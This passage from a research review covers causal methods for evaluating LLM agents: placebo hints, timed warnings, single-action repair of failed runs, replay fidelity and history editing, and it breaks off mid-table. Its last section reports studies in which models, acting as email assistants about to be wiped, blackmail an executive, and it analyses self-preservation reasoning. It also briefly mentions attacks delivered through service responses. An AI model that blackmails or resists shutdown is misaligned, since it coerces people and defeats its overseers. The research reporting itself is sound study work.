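Across all three conditions, 249 of the newer model's runs found the state, and 90 of those finished the task. A run can't finish without the state, so those 90 are all the successes. Subtracting the successes in the hint and placebo runs leaves 21 or 22 among the 90 valid runs with no message, or about 24%. The hint, at 31%, thus looks harmful compared with the placebo, at 44%, but slightly helpful compared with no message. In the equation above, the total effect of about +7 points is the sum of −13 for the content and +20 for getting any message.

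If the runs were independent, that 20-point gap would be nearly three standard errors, although nobody planned this comparison in advance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, placebo runs instead found the state less often than runs without a message. On the 85 seeds with valid runs of both kinds, the rates were 64.7% and 72.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

After finding the state, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished the task 97.6% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 36.1%, so the newer model's failures mostly came after that step. These rates can't fairly show how the hint affected the later steps, because the hint changed which runs found the state. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against selecting cases by anything the treatment could have affected. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, keeping only the runs that found the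 state would drop 19 hint runs and only one placebo run, and the remaining hint runs might be on easier seeds.

*Instability Floors* (2026), which covers clinical agents, recommends setting the earlier event directly instead of sorting runs by whether it happened. Here that would mean giving the state to some runs but not others, then comparing how they continue.

### A warning at the wrong moment

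A placebo can also test timing if it delivers the same message at a different moment. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied tool failures that look like normal results, such as a negative price in the expected format. Their monitor checks each result against rules learned from fault-free runs and attaches a warning when a result breaks one.

In the timing experiment, the warning was a general caution that the result might be unreliable. It arrived either with the faulty result or with the next result that the monitor judged normal. Two further conditions attached it to every result or to none. Two DeepSeek models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, attempted 57 tasks in each condition, with these numbers of completions:

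| When the warning arrived | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 14 |
| With the faulty result | 16 | 17 |
| With the next normal result | 17 | 15 |
| With every result | 20 | 26 |

The agents completed 33 of 114 runs with the well-timed warning and 32 of 114 with the late one, a difference of 0.88 percentage points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that an effect is absent. The analyst should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. This interval excludes a 10-point benefit from good timing, but it does not exclude a 5-point benefit or a 4-point loss.

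Panthi and Abdelfattah more cautiously state that the design could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. They took that figure from another control experiment with the same number of pairs and a wider interval. Still, the two results differed in only 11 of the 114 pairs, so the interval here depends on very few runs.

The experiment also didn't establish that a single warning helps. The well-timed warning raised completions by 7.0 points for V4 Flash and 5.3 for V4 Pro, but both gains could easily be due to chance. If the warning had no effect, changing its timing couldn't matter. The late warning also usually came soon after the fault, so the result doesn't show what a much longer delay would do.

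Warning at every step did much better, with gains of 14.0 points for V4 Flash and 21.1 for V4 Pro. Panthi and Abdelfattah audited the messages and found that every warning also listed tools the agent could use instead, which none of the 270 tool descriptions did. That information, rather than the constant reminders to be careful, could explain the gains. With V4 Pro, constant warnings turned 14 failures into successes, and in nine of those runs the agent used a substitute that a warning had named.

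Excluding those nine successes raises the p-value for V4 Pro from 0.004 to 0.45, but this test is unfair because it removes successes from only one side of the comparison. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore ran the same 57 tasks again under three conditions. Over both models, the agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with constant warnings that left out the tool names, and 43 with the full constant warnings. The warnings without names raised the completion rate by 0.88 percentage points (95% interval −6.14 to 7.89), and restoring the names raised it by another 11.40 (2.63 to 20.18).

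The evidence is stronger for V4 Pro, which again completed 12 more tasks with full warnings than with none. V4 Flash completed only two more, compared with eight in the first experiment, mainly because it did better without warnings the second time.

The audit also changes what the timing result means. The well-timed and late warnings both named substitute tools, which an agent can still use a step or two later. The small difference between them is therefore weak evidence about how much timing matters for a warning that only flags one wrong result.

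## Replacing one action in a failed run

The hint study compared one message with another, but when the intervention is an action, the matching placebo is the action the agent originally took. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this comparison to score how well a model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single step. The best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. But the study kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovers by itself, which were half of the failures collected.

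### How causal repair works

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop. An agent settles late-delivery claims, handles product recalls and records damaged stock, using tools that look up records, issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust inventory. A program then checks the shop's final state, down to the cent.

When a run fails, another model, the diagnoser, reads the full record. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action. After checking that the replayed observations match the record, the harness restores the run to just before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue alone. The harness discards the diagnoser's fields for reasons and summaries and shortens other free text, so the diagnoser can't explain anything to the agent. The replacement can help only through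 what it does or what it makes the agent look up.

The agent continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action, which serves as the placebo. Let $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{own}}$ be the numbers of successes in the two sets. Causal repair is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{S_{\text{new}}}{5} - \frac{S_{\text{own}}}{5}$$

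If the agent succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations after the replacement and 1 of 5 after its own action, causal repair is 80% − 20%, or +60 points. Two diagnosers got exactly this result on a late-delivery claim. The agent had paid the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. These are the results for all 13 diagnosers on that run:

| Diagnosers | Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
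|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | New email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | New email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Larger refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

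Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced a correct refund of €2.66 with one of €12.26. The agent can't reverse a refund, so every continuation with the larger refund failed, while three of the five that kept the original refund succeeded.

Scores for a single run are very noisy. If the agent succeeds half the time whichever action it takes, the two sets of five continuations will still differ by at least 60 points about 11% of the time. The benchmark's results are therefore averages over 62 runs.

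### Why a second chance needs its own control

Rerunning a whole task, as in the robot experiment, partly measures how much of a recovery is due to luck, but an agent that starts over has a different chance of success from one that continues from step 43. The placebo in ReplayRCA starts from the same step as the replacement, so both sets of continuations have the same history. Xiao and colleagues also split runs at a shared state but ran each branch only once. Running five continuations per branch averages out some of the randomness in the agent's choices.

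In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks and built SymTrace, a tool for replaying them. Letting each team start over up to three times, with no information about what had gone wrong, repaired 6.90% of the failures. Both kinds of feedback repaired fewer: 4.29% when the team was asked to reflect on its previous answer, and 3.73% when generic criticism was added.

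A rerun can also succeed without fixing anything. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the web pages the team had extracted lacked the data. In a rerun, the team gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general historical patterns.

The 6.90% may understate how often failed runs succeed by luck when repeated. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each under the original settings, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. At that rate, repeating all 600 original runs once would lose about 34 of the 64 successes. Gains and losses should balance on average between plain repeats, so about 34 of the 536 failures should become successes, which is 6.3% in a single attempt. The reruns behind the 6.90% gained only 37 successes even with up to three attempts, possibly because their prompt differed from the original and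 mentioned an earlier failed or uncertain attempt.

Luan and colleagues got a better result by replaying each run up to a step that showed signs of trouble, then adding an instruction that described those signs. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. But the instruction in those two controls was only a generic request to recheck the step, so the comparison changed both the location and the advice. Separating their effects would require testing the generic request at the suspicious step.

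*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had no matching control. Its method edits a plan or an instruction partway through a failed run, then continues from there three times. The continuations succeeded 17.6% of the time on two harder sets of web and general-assistant tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems. These are percentages of continuations, not of failed runs, and most failed web and assistant runs had edits at several points. The first two figures are nevertheless often quoted as 18% to 28% of failures repaired.

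Ma and colleagues compared their method with two others that criticise the final answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. But those methods start from the end of the run, so they can't show how often the agent would have succeeded from the edited step without the edit. The model that wrote the edits also had access to the correct answer, although it was instructed not to reveal it.

Luck could explain much of the maths result. The agents had failed only 214 of 2,400 problems, so their mean success rate $\mu$ was about 0.91. By the formula for plain reruns, $r_0 = (1-\text{ICC})\,\mu$, an ICC of 0.46 would be enough for 49% of the failures to turn into successes with no edit, but nobody measured the ICC here. Ma and colleagues also count a guess about the cause of a failure as validated when at least two of three continuations succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of success from that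 point would meet this standard half the time, regardless of the edit's content.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even weaker criterion, holding a step responsible for a failure if any one of three replacements leads to success. If continuations succeed 10% of the time regardless of the replacement, trying three replacements at each of ten steps will find at least one "responsible" step 96% of the time. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but for 354 of those repairs, a model predicted the outcome and no agent finished the run.

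ReplayRCA's placebo repeats the agent's recorded action exactly, so the score can still credit a diagnoser with gains the agent would have made by choosing again. Suppose an agent's final action was wrong, but the agent would choose correctly half the time if it tried again. Repeating the recorded action always reproduces the failure, so a diagnoser that supplies the right action scores +100 points, although a retry alone would have gained 50. Another set of continuations, in which the agent chooses a new action at that step, would show how much the diagnoser adds beyond a retry.

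### Keeping only stable failures

Canale and Soulis had small models attempt 792 tasks, which produced 124 clean failures (ones not due to software faults or running out of steps). Each agent then retried its failed task twice, and Canale and Soulis kept the 78 runs for which at least one retry also failed. To calibrate, the harness restored each of these runs to its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, repeated that action and let the agent continue five times. Canale and Soulis kept the 62 runs in which at most one continuation succeeded. The average success rate of these runs in the calibration was 3.5%.

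The filter makes repairs easier to detect. If an agent already recovers 60% of the time, even a perfect replacement can raise that rate by only 40 percentage points, and chance alone can produce a larger difference between two sets of five continuations. But the filter is imprecise with only five continuations, and a run with a true recovery rate of 30% would pass it about 53% of the time.

The filter also covers only one moment in each run. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps of the same 62 runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 3.5% in the calibration. Many random steps probably come before the first irreversible action, when the agent can still look up what it missed. *Before the Fall* similarly compares an agent's chance of failure from partway through a run with its chance from the start, to distinguish tasks the agent could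 never do from failures that develop during the run.

Canale and Soulis describe the 27.7% as the spontaneous recovery that the placebo removes from every score. For the steps that diagnosers chose, the placebo removed only about 2 to 12 points, depending on the model. The control still has to use the chosen step, because subtracting one fixed amount for luck would have been wrong for nearly every diagnosis.

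Because of the filter, the results describe persistent failures by small models. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The most successful agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced none. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from it separately, but only three of 210 first attempts met the repeat-failure rule. All three then failed the calibration because the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations. If a capable agent's remaining failures are mostly bad luck, the benchmark excludes the failures its operator would want to repair, and replacing an action would improve those runs less.

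### Thirteen diagnosers and the last step

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok 4.7's replacements and 4.5% after the placebo. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest causal repair, +32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences among the 13 models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

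That doesn't show that the models are equally good. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two of the leading models would take about 84 runs, and they had 62. Letting Claude Haiku 5.5 reason for longer raised its score by 15.2 points, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs a second time, its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its scores on individual runs changed by an average of 21 points.

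Many benchmarks score a diagnosis by whether it names the same step as a label. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of airline and retail tasks. The last step is a weaker choice under replay. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 17.1 points lower (95% interval 6 to 28) when it had to act at the last step (+28.1) than when it could choose any step (+45.2). The placebo can't have caused this loss, since repeating the last action never succeeds. A more likely reason is that by the last step the agent has already made refunds or cancellations that one action can't correct.

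Intervening late is sometimes the right choice. Across all 13 models, 117 diagnoses targeted the final step without being required to, and the agent then succeeded in 90% of continuations. Those runs typically needed only one closing action. Forcing the last step on every run imposes the same timing whether or not the failure is still repairable.

### Choosing the moment without knowing the ending

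In practice, someone supervising an agent has to act before the run is over. Canale and Soulis tested five models as live supervisors on the same 62 failures, mixed with 25 control runs that would have succeeded. The supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action before each irreversible step, on average 17 times per run. It could replace only one action per run, and it never learned how the run had ended.

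The score for a run is the causal repair of the intervention minus a charge of 5 points for interrupting. Raising the agent's success rate from 20% to 80% therefore earns 55 points, and an interruption that changes nothing costs 5. Never intervening scores zero. In this table, the first two columns of scores leave out the charge and cover only the 62 failures:

| Model | Diagnosis after the run | Live supervision | Interventions in control runs | Net live score, all 87 runs |
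|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse live than after the fact (95% interval 5 to 23), although it was one of the better models at diagnosis. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference between them. It is less clear that GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is larger than the other models' gaps. It is about 10 points larger than GPT-6 Luna's, but the interval for that difference includes zero if the two estimates are independent.

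The limit on when a supervisor may act doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in 90% of its valid after-the-fact diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step where a live supervisor could also have acted. But when supervising live, it tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After an early lookup, the agent still has to make the later decision itself and can repeat its mistake.

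Live supervision differs from diagnosis because the supervisor doesn't know that the run will fail, can't see the later steps, and can intervene only once. Telling the supervisor that the run will fail, while still hiding the later steps, would show how much of the gap between the two comes from not knowing the outcome.

The control runs suggest that needless interventions do little harm. On average, they changed the success rate by between 0 and 0.8 points, so nearly all of the measured loss came from the 5-point charge. But the calibration kept only runs in which the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, which excluded 24 of the 65 recorded successes. An interruption is most likely to do damage in those fragile runs, as the critic did to MiniMax.

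Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful runs used as controls and none of the failed runs, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognizing Qwen's style and leaving its runs alone. To check this, Canale and Soulis gave four of the supervisors six more successful runs from the weaker agents. Overall, the supervisors intervened in 5 of 59 reviews of the weaker agents' successful runs and 16 of 90 reviews of Qwen's, the opposite of what would happen if they were leaving Qwen's runs alone.

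The net scores depend heavily on the share of runs that failed. Failures made up 71% of the live test but about 16% of the original 792 attempts. If failures had made up 16% of the live test and everything else had stayed the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash's net score would drop from +29 to about +7.

### A repair need not reveal the cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Having the agent read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could having it issue the right amount at step 40. Both replacements can receive full credit, though only the first corrects the original mistake. Ma and colleagues found that any of several edits could repair the same failure.

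A diagnoser may not need to know the right answer. In some OpsWorld tasks, essential information is in an image, such as a photographed form. Two of the 13 diagnosers can't process images, yet they scored +39.4 and +42.4 on these tasks, about average for the group. In 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks, the agent had never opened an image, so telling it to open one was often sufficient.

Agreement with other models about where a run went wrong poorly predicts a model's ability to repair it. GPT-6 Astra named the step most often chosen by the other models in 87% of runs, more than any other diagnoser, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Some failures have more than one cause, so correcting only the mistake that started the failure would not make the run succeed. When the checker found three or more kinds of error in a run, average causal repair was only +13.4 points, and five of the 62 runs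 were not repaired by any model.

A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected step as the cause of the failure, because the agent may be unable to do what the intervention requires. Ma and colleagues classed 29% to 67% of their edited attempts on the web and assistant tasks as inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, their method solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

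## Whether a restored run matches the original

Replacing an action in a failed run shows what the action did only if the continuations with the original action and with its replacement both start from the run's actual state. A restored state can look correct and still differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored five copies of each. The five copies of each state agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed. The saved files matched byte for byte but did not include the position of a random-number stream.

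### What a saved state has to contain

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between the environment state, the process state and the history. The environment state is the world the agent acts on, such as a shop's orders, refunds and stock. The process state belongs to the running software and includes open files and the position of each random-number stream. The agent sees neither directly and sees only the history, which is the text of its instructions, its earlier actions and their results.

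A seed in effect gives a program a fixed list of random numbers to use in order. Suppose a simulated tool fails whenever the next number is below 0.20, and the list begins 0.71, 0.12, 0.55, 0.90, 0.46, 0.08. The original run used three numbers before the decision point, so its next three calls draw 0.90, 0.46 and 0.08, and the third call fails. A copy restored into a new process with the same seed starts the list again, so it draws 0.71, 0.12 and 0.55, and the second call fails. Every copy restored like this has the same mismatch with the original, so comparing the copies with one another can't reveal it.

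### The snapshot experiment

The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to work out hidden entries in a grid. The 24 states came from tasks in six subject areas with 5 or 21 hidden entries, and were taken a third or two-thirds of the way through the task. A fixed script with access to the right answers continued each run. No model was involved, so any difference between continuations had to come from the environment or the software.

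One common check restores five copies of a snapshot and compares their hashes (short fingerprints of the saved content). With tool failures switched off, the snapshots passed this check for all 108 distinct states tried and for 17 more taken from a model's runs. The check also caught all 45 deliberate changes to single fields. But the changed fields were already in the snapshot, so catching them couldn't show whether the snapshot was missing anything.

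With failures switched on, these are the numbers of states, out of 24, in which the continuation differed from the original run:

| How the experimenters recreated the state | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Re-execute the recorded actions up to the decision point | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the snapshot, with a separate seed for each state | 9 | 20 |
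| Restore the snapshot, with one seed for all states | 18 | 24 |
| Restore the snapshot, with no fixed seed | 14 | 21 |
| Restore the snapshot and the stream's position | 0 | 0 |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that continuations with unrelated sequences of tool failures would differ in about 45% and 84% of states, or roughly 11 and 20 of the 24. The faulty copies therefore matched the original about as often as runs with unrelated failures would. Re-executing the recorded actions avoided the problem because it used up the same random numbers as the original run. This might not work with the benchmark's own runner, which handles several tasks in parallel using one stream of random numbers.

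The final scores did not differ in any condition. The script could try up to ten times for each hidden entry, and at a 20% failure rate the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 10 million. The scores were therefore almost certain to match wherever the stream started, so a check on scores alone would have passed every faulty copy. An agent that gives up after one failed call could have ended with a different score. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such replay errors change what a model-driven agent does.

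Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a different fault when they tested a second environment, AppWorld. It simulates a person's phone, music, payment and other apps, which an agent operates by writing code. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, the program kept using the databases it held in memory and gave no error message. They found the problem by comparing the restored content with the saved content. After they fixed it, all 25 copies from five short scripted runs matched.

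Other hidden differences can survive stricter checks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. They did this once with the declared seed and once with the random stream reset before every step. The number of runs that passed depended on what they compared:

| What had to match the original | Declared seed | Stream reset at every step |
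|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results | 70 | 70 |

Most of the strict failures under the declared seed came from printed login token expiry times. This text doesn't affect a fixed script, but an agent that reads it might respond differently.

In one run with 20 logins, both versions passed the strictest check and had identical database rows, but one had issued 20 different login tokens and the other had issued the same token 20 times. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out and tried to use the first token again. The token still worked in the version with 20 tokens but not in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token. This shows that an intervention can depend on something the unedited run never used, but not how common the problem is, because Liu and Lu chose the case for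 being informative.

### Which questions need exact replay

Replay is exact if continuing with the same script and the same random numbers reproduces the original continuation in every detail. It matches in distribution if repeated continuations, each with fresh random numbers, produce the same mix of results as continuations from the original state would.

Exact replay is necessary for questions about one particular run, such as whether it would have succeeded with the same tool failures if a reviewer had left step 12 alone. Estimating how much the review changes the chance of success from step 12 onwards requires only that restored runs match the original in distribution. This is enough for the causal-repair score because it compares success rates. Starting the stream at the wrong position would not bias the score, because failures drawn from elsewhere in the stream are just as good a sample.

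Identical continuations are a good sign when the aim is to replay a run exactly, but continuations used to estimate an average must draw different random numbers. If five copies restart from the same seed, they can all meet the same tool failures, and the experimenter learns less than from five independent continuations.

Starting both branches from the same restored copy makes the comparison between them fair even if the copy differs from the original, but the result is about the copy. To connect it to the original run, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend also continuing the copy unedited and comparing that continuation with the original. If the experimenter restores each branch separately, they also need to compare the two restored states.

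### Common random numbers

When an experimenter can control the random numbers, giving both branches the same ones makes the comparison more precise. Suppose all the luck in a run comes down to one number $U$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a hint the run succeeds if $U$ is below 0.5, and with the hint it succeeds if $U$ is below 0.6. These are the results for pairs of branches:

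| | Separate numbers | Shared number |
|---|---|---|
| Only the branch with the hint succeeds | 30% | 10% |
| Only the branch without the hint succeeds | 20% | 0% |
| Average gain from the hint | 10 points | 10 points |
| Variance of the difference | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Sharing the number leaves the average gain unchanged but reduces the number of pairs needed for a given precision by more than four-fifths. The general formula is

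$$\text{Var}(Y_1 - Y_0) = \text{Var}(Y_1) + \text{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)$$

so sharing helps whenever it makes the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together.

Recovery and disruption rates, like those in the critic experiment, depend on the pairing. For this hint, the recovery rate is 60% and the disruption rate is 40% with separate numbers, but they are 20% and 0% with a shared number.

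*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models by using the same random numbers to choose each model's next token. On standard benchmarks, this led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

Agents are harder to pair in this way because their branches soon diverge. If a hint leads to one extra tool call, that call uses up a random number and every later draw is off by one. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) partly solves this problem for disease simulations by giving each kind of decision, such as whether someone becomes infected, its own stream of random numbers. A simulated shop could likewise give each tool its own stream, so that an extra lookup wouldn't change which refunds fail. The model's choices remain a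 problem, because once two branches contain different text, the same random number no longer applies to the same choice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves this as an unsolved refinement.

### Models served over the internet

Exact replay also requires the model to give the same response to the same request, and hosted models often don't. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *AgentReplay* (2026) notes that special software can keep the order fixed but restricts how the provider may run the model.

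Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, which gave four pairs of responses to compare. None of the pairs matched, but all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The hosted test was very small, and they can't rule out that the provider ignored the seed.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response and returns it whenever the same request comes up again. The system can rebuild a run up to the decision point without calling the model. After the intervention, however, the requests are new, so the log has no stored responses for them.

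The experimenter then has to rely on repeated continuations, and should run those with and without the intervention in the same period because hosted models change over time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording agent runs, treats repeating a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

### Editing the history but not the world

To test whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, an experimenter can restore the state and change only the text the agent sees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of edit:

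- correcting the errors in the history
- attributing the same words to a different source
- substituting harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary

Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them to the model, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as its own reasoning.

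Correcting an error in the history is riskier when the error also changed the environment. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong order at step 10, and by step 20 has a 10% chance of success because it sometimes notices the mistake. Restarting before the mistake and preventing it would give an 80% chance. If the experimenter instead restores step 20 and edits the history to show the right cancellation, the database still contains the wrong one. The agent then has no reason to look for a mistake, and its chance of success falls to zero.

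The edit makes it look as if having the mistake in the history helps by 10 points, although the mistake itself lowered performance by 70. Both figures are correct, but the 10 points measure only the effect of what the agent sees when the world is already damaged. No ordinary run could pair a record of the right cancellation with a database containing the wrong one, so the agent would never face this situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination "off-support". To measure the mistake's full effect, the experimenter must restart before it or correct the history and the world together. Some experiments on coding agents make the opposite change, altering the repository instead of the history.

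Context compression avoids this difficulty. When a run's history grows too long for the model, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. This changes only what the agent sees, so the full history and the summary can both be paired with the same environment state.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied 590 points in AppWorld runs where a summary replaced the agent's earlier text. MiniMax-M3 was both the agent and the writer of the summaries. From each point, they continued the run three to five times with the original text and the same number of times with the summary, for up to five actions each, making 4,640 continuations in total. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or caused an error about 11 more times per 100 continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran the analysis of the released data, which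 counts repeated calls as well as blocked actions and errors. The summary continuations had 0.13 more such actions on average after one step and 0.51 more after five (95% interval 0.43 to 0.59).

Min and colleagues recreated each state by re-executing the recorded code. They checked that both branches used the same task and code, but nobody has measured whether the resulting states matched. Liu and Lu's results, from an older version of AppWorld, show that the same code can leave different database rows. Such differences probably don't explain the effect. Both branches used the same procedure, so random mismatches should be equally common in each and would mostly add noise. They would matter more for a claim about any single compression.

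Five actions also can't show whether the agent eventually recovers. A later study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran AppWorld continuations to the end with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. At each of 197 compressions, it ran nine continuations with the summary and nine without it. The summary lengthened the rest of the run in 151 cases but cut the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in only 11. Those 11 are unlikely to be all luck, because chance alone would produce only about three even if the agent succeeded half the time at every compression, with or without the summary.

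The later study switched off further compression after each compression it tested, so it measured the blip with no later intervention. Min and colleagues prove that these blips add up to the total effect of compressing throughout, provided they are averaged over the compressions that occur when the compressor is in regular use. In the earlier example with two reviewed calls, this means measuring the effect of the second review only in runs that have already had the first. The second review adds nothing in those runs, so the sum is correct.

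### What the proposed standard would cost

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should either change that thing and continue from a restored state to show what happens, or use a method already validated against such experiments. Any replay should come with a measurement of how well the restored run matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including those of Ma and colleagues and Bonagiri and colleagues.

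Labels taken from finished runs can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analyzed a set of attacks on agents in which 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services. That figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way.

Checking replay with a fixed script takes little compute because it needs no model calls. But even if the 24 states were a random sample, 24 matches would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 states without a mismatch.

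The experiments on history require far more continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have outlined, but not run, one that compares eight versions of the history from 288 states, with three continuations each. That comes to about 6,900 continuations if every state gets every version. The experiment could reliably detect differences of 8 to 10 points, but showing that two versions differ by less than 5 points would take roughly three times as much data.

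Replaying only some decisions takes less compute. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, trained a search agent by predicting the value of each decision, then replaying a random subset to correct the predictions. Because each decision's chance of selection is known, the average stays correct even if the predictions are poor, as with the weighted estimator for tool calls. But this doesn't verify the cause of each failure, and a decision with a small chance of selection gets a very noisy correction if it is replayed.

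For claims about averages, the unedited continuation is probably the most useful part of the standard. It adds one more branch per state, and in the snapshot experiment it revealed a fault that didn't show up in hashes or final scores. How much more accurate the restoration should be depends on how sensitive agents are to small replay errors. An experimenter could measure that sensitivity by restoring the same states with and without the stream's position and having a model, instead of a script, finish the runs.

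## Editing the agent's reasoning or its search results

Even when a restored run matches the original, whether an edit has any effect can depend on its wording. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to steer models away from blackmail by adding a sentence to the models' reasoning, such as an expression of doubt. Sentences the model itself might have written at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail, but sentences the researchers wrote barely changed how often it happened.

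### Resampling a chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers or acts. In the blackmail scenario, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models. They measured the effect of each sentence by resampling:

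1. Keep the chain up to the sentence under study, and delete that sentence and everything after it.
2. Let the model continue from there to a final action, 100 times.
3. Select the continuations whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the deleted one.
4. Compare how often these end in blackmail, or in a milder action such as a professional appeal, with the results when the original sentence stays in place.

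The model may express the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore also calculated the effect using only continuations in which the idea never returned. By this measure, statements of self-preservation had little effect and planning sentences had the most. But this measure selects continuations by what happened after the edit, which Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn against. A continuation that never mentions a plan for blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, so the high score for planning is partly a result of the selection. The result for self-preservation has separate support, because inserting such statements also had almost no effect.

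### Sentences the model might have written

The inserted sentences expressed doubt, an ethical concern, a possible consequence, an alternative, a question or a pause. Some were foreign, meaning that a person, another model or the same model in a different context wrote them. The others were resampled, meaning that the model generated several possible next sentences where the insertion would go, and Macar and colleagues kept those closest to the intended meaning.

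Foreign sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while resampled ones reduced it much more, in some cases by 100%. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion (figures in percent):

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
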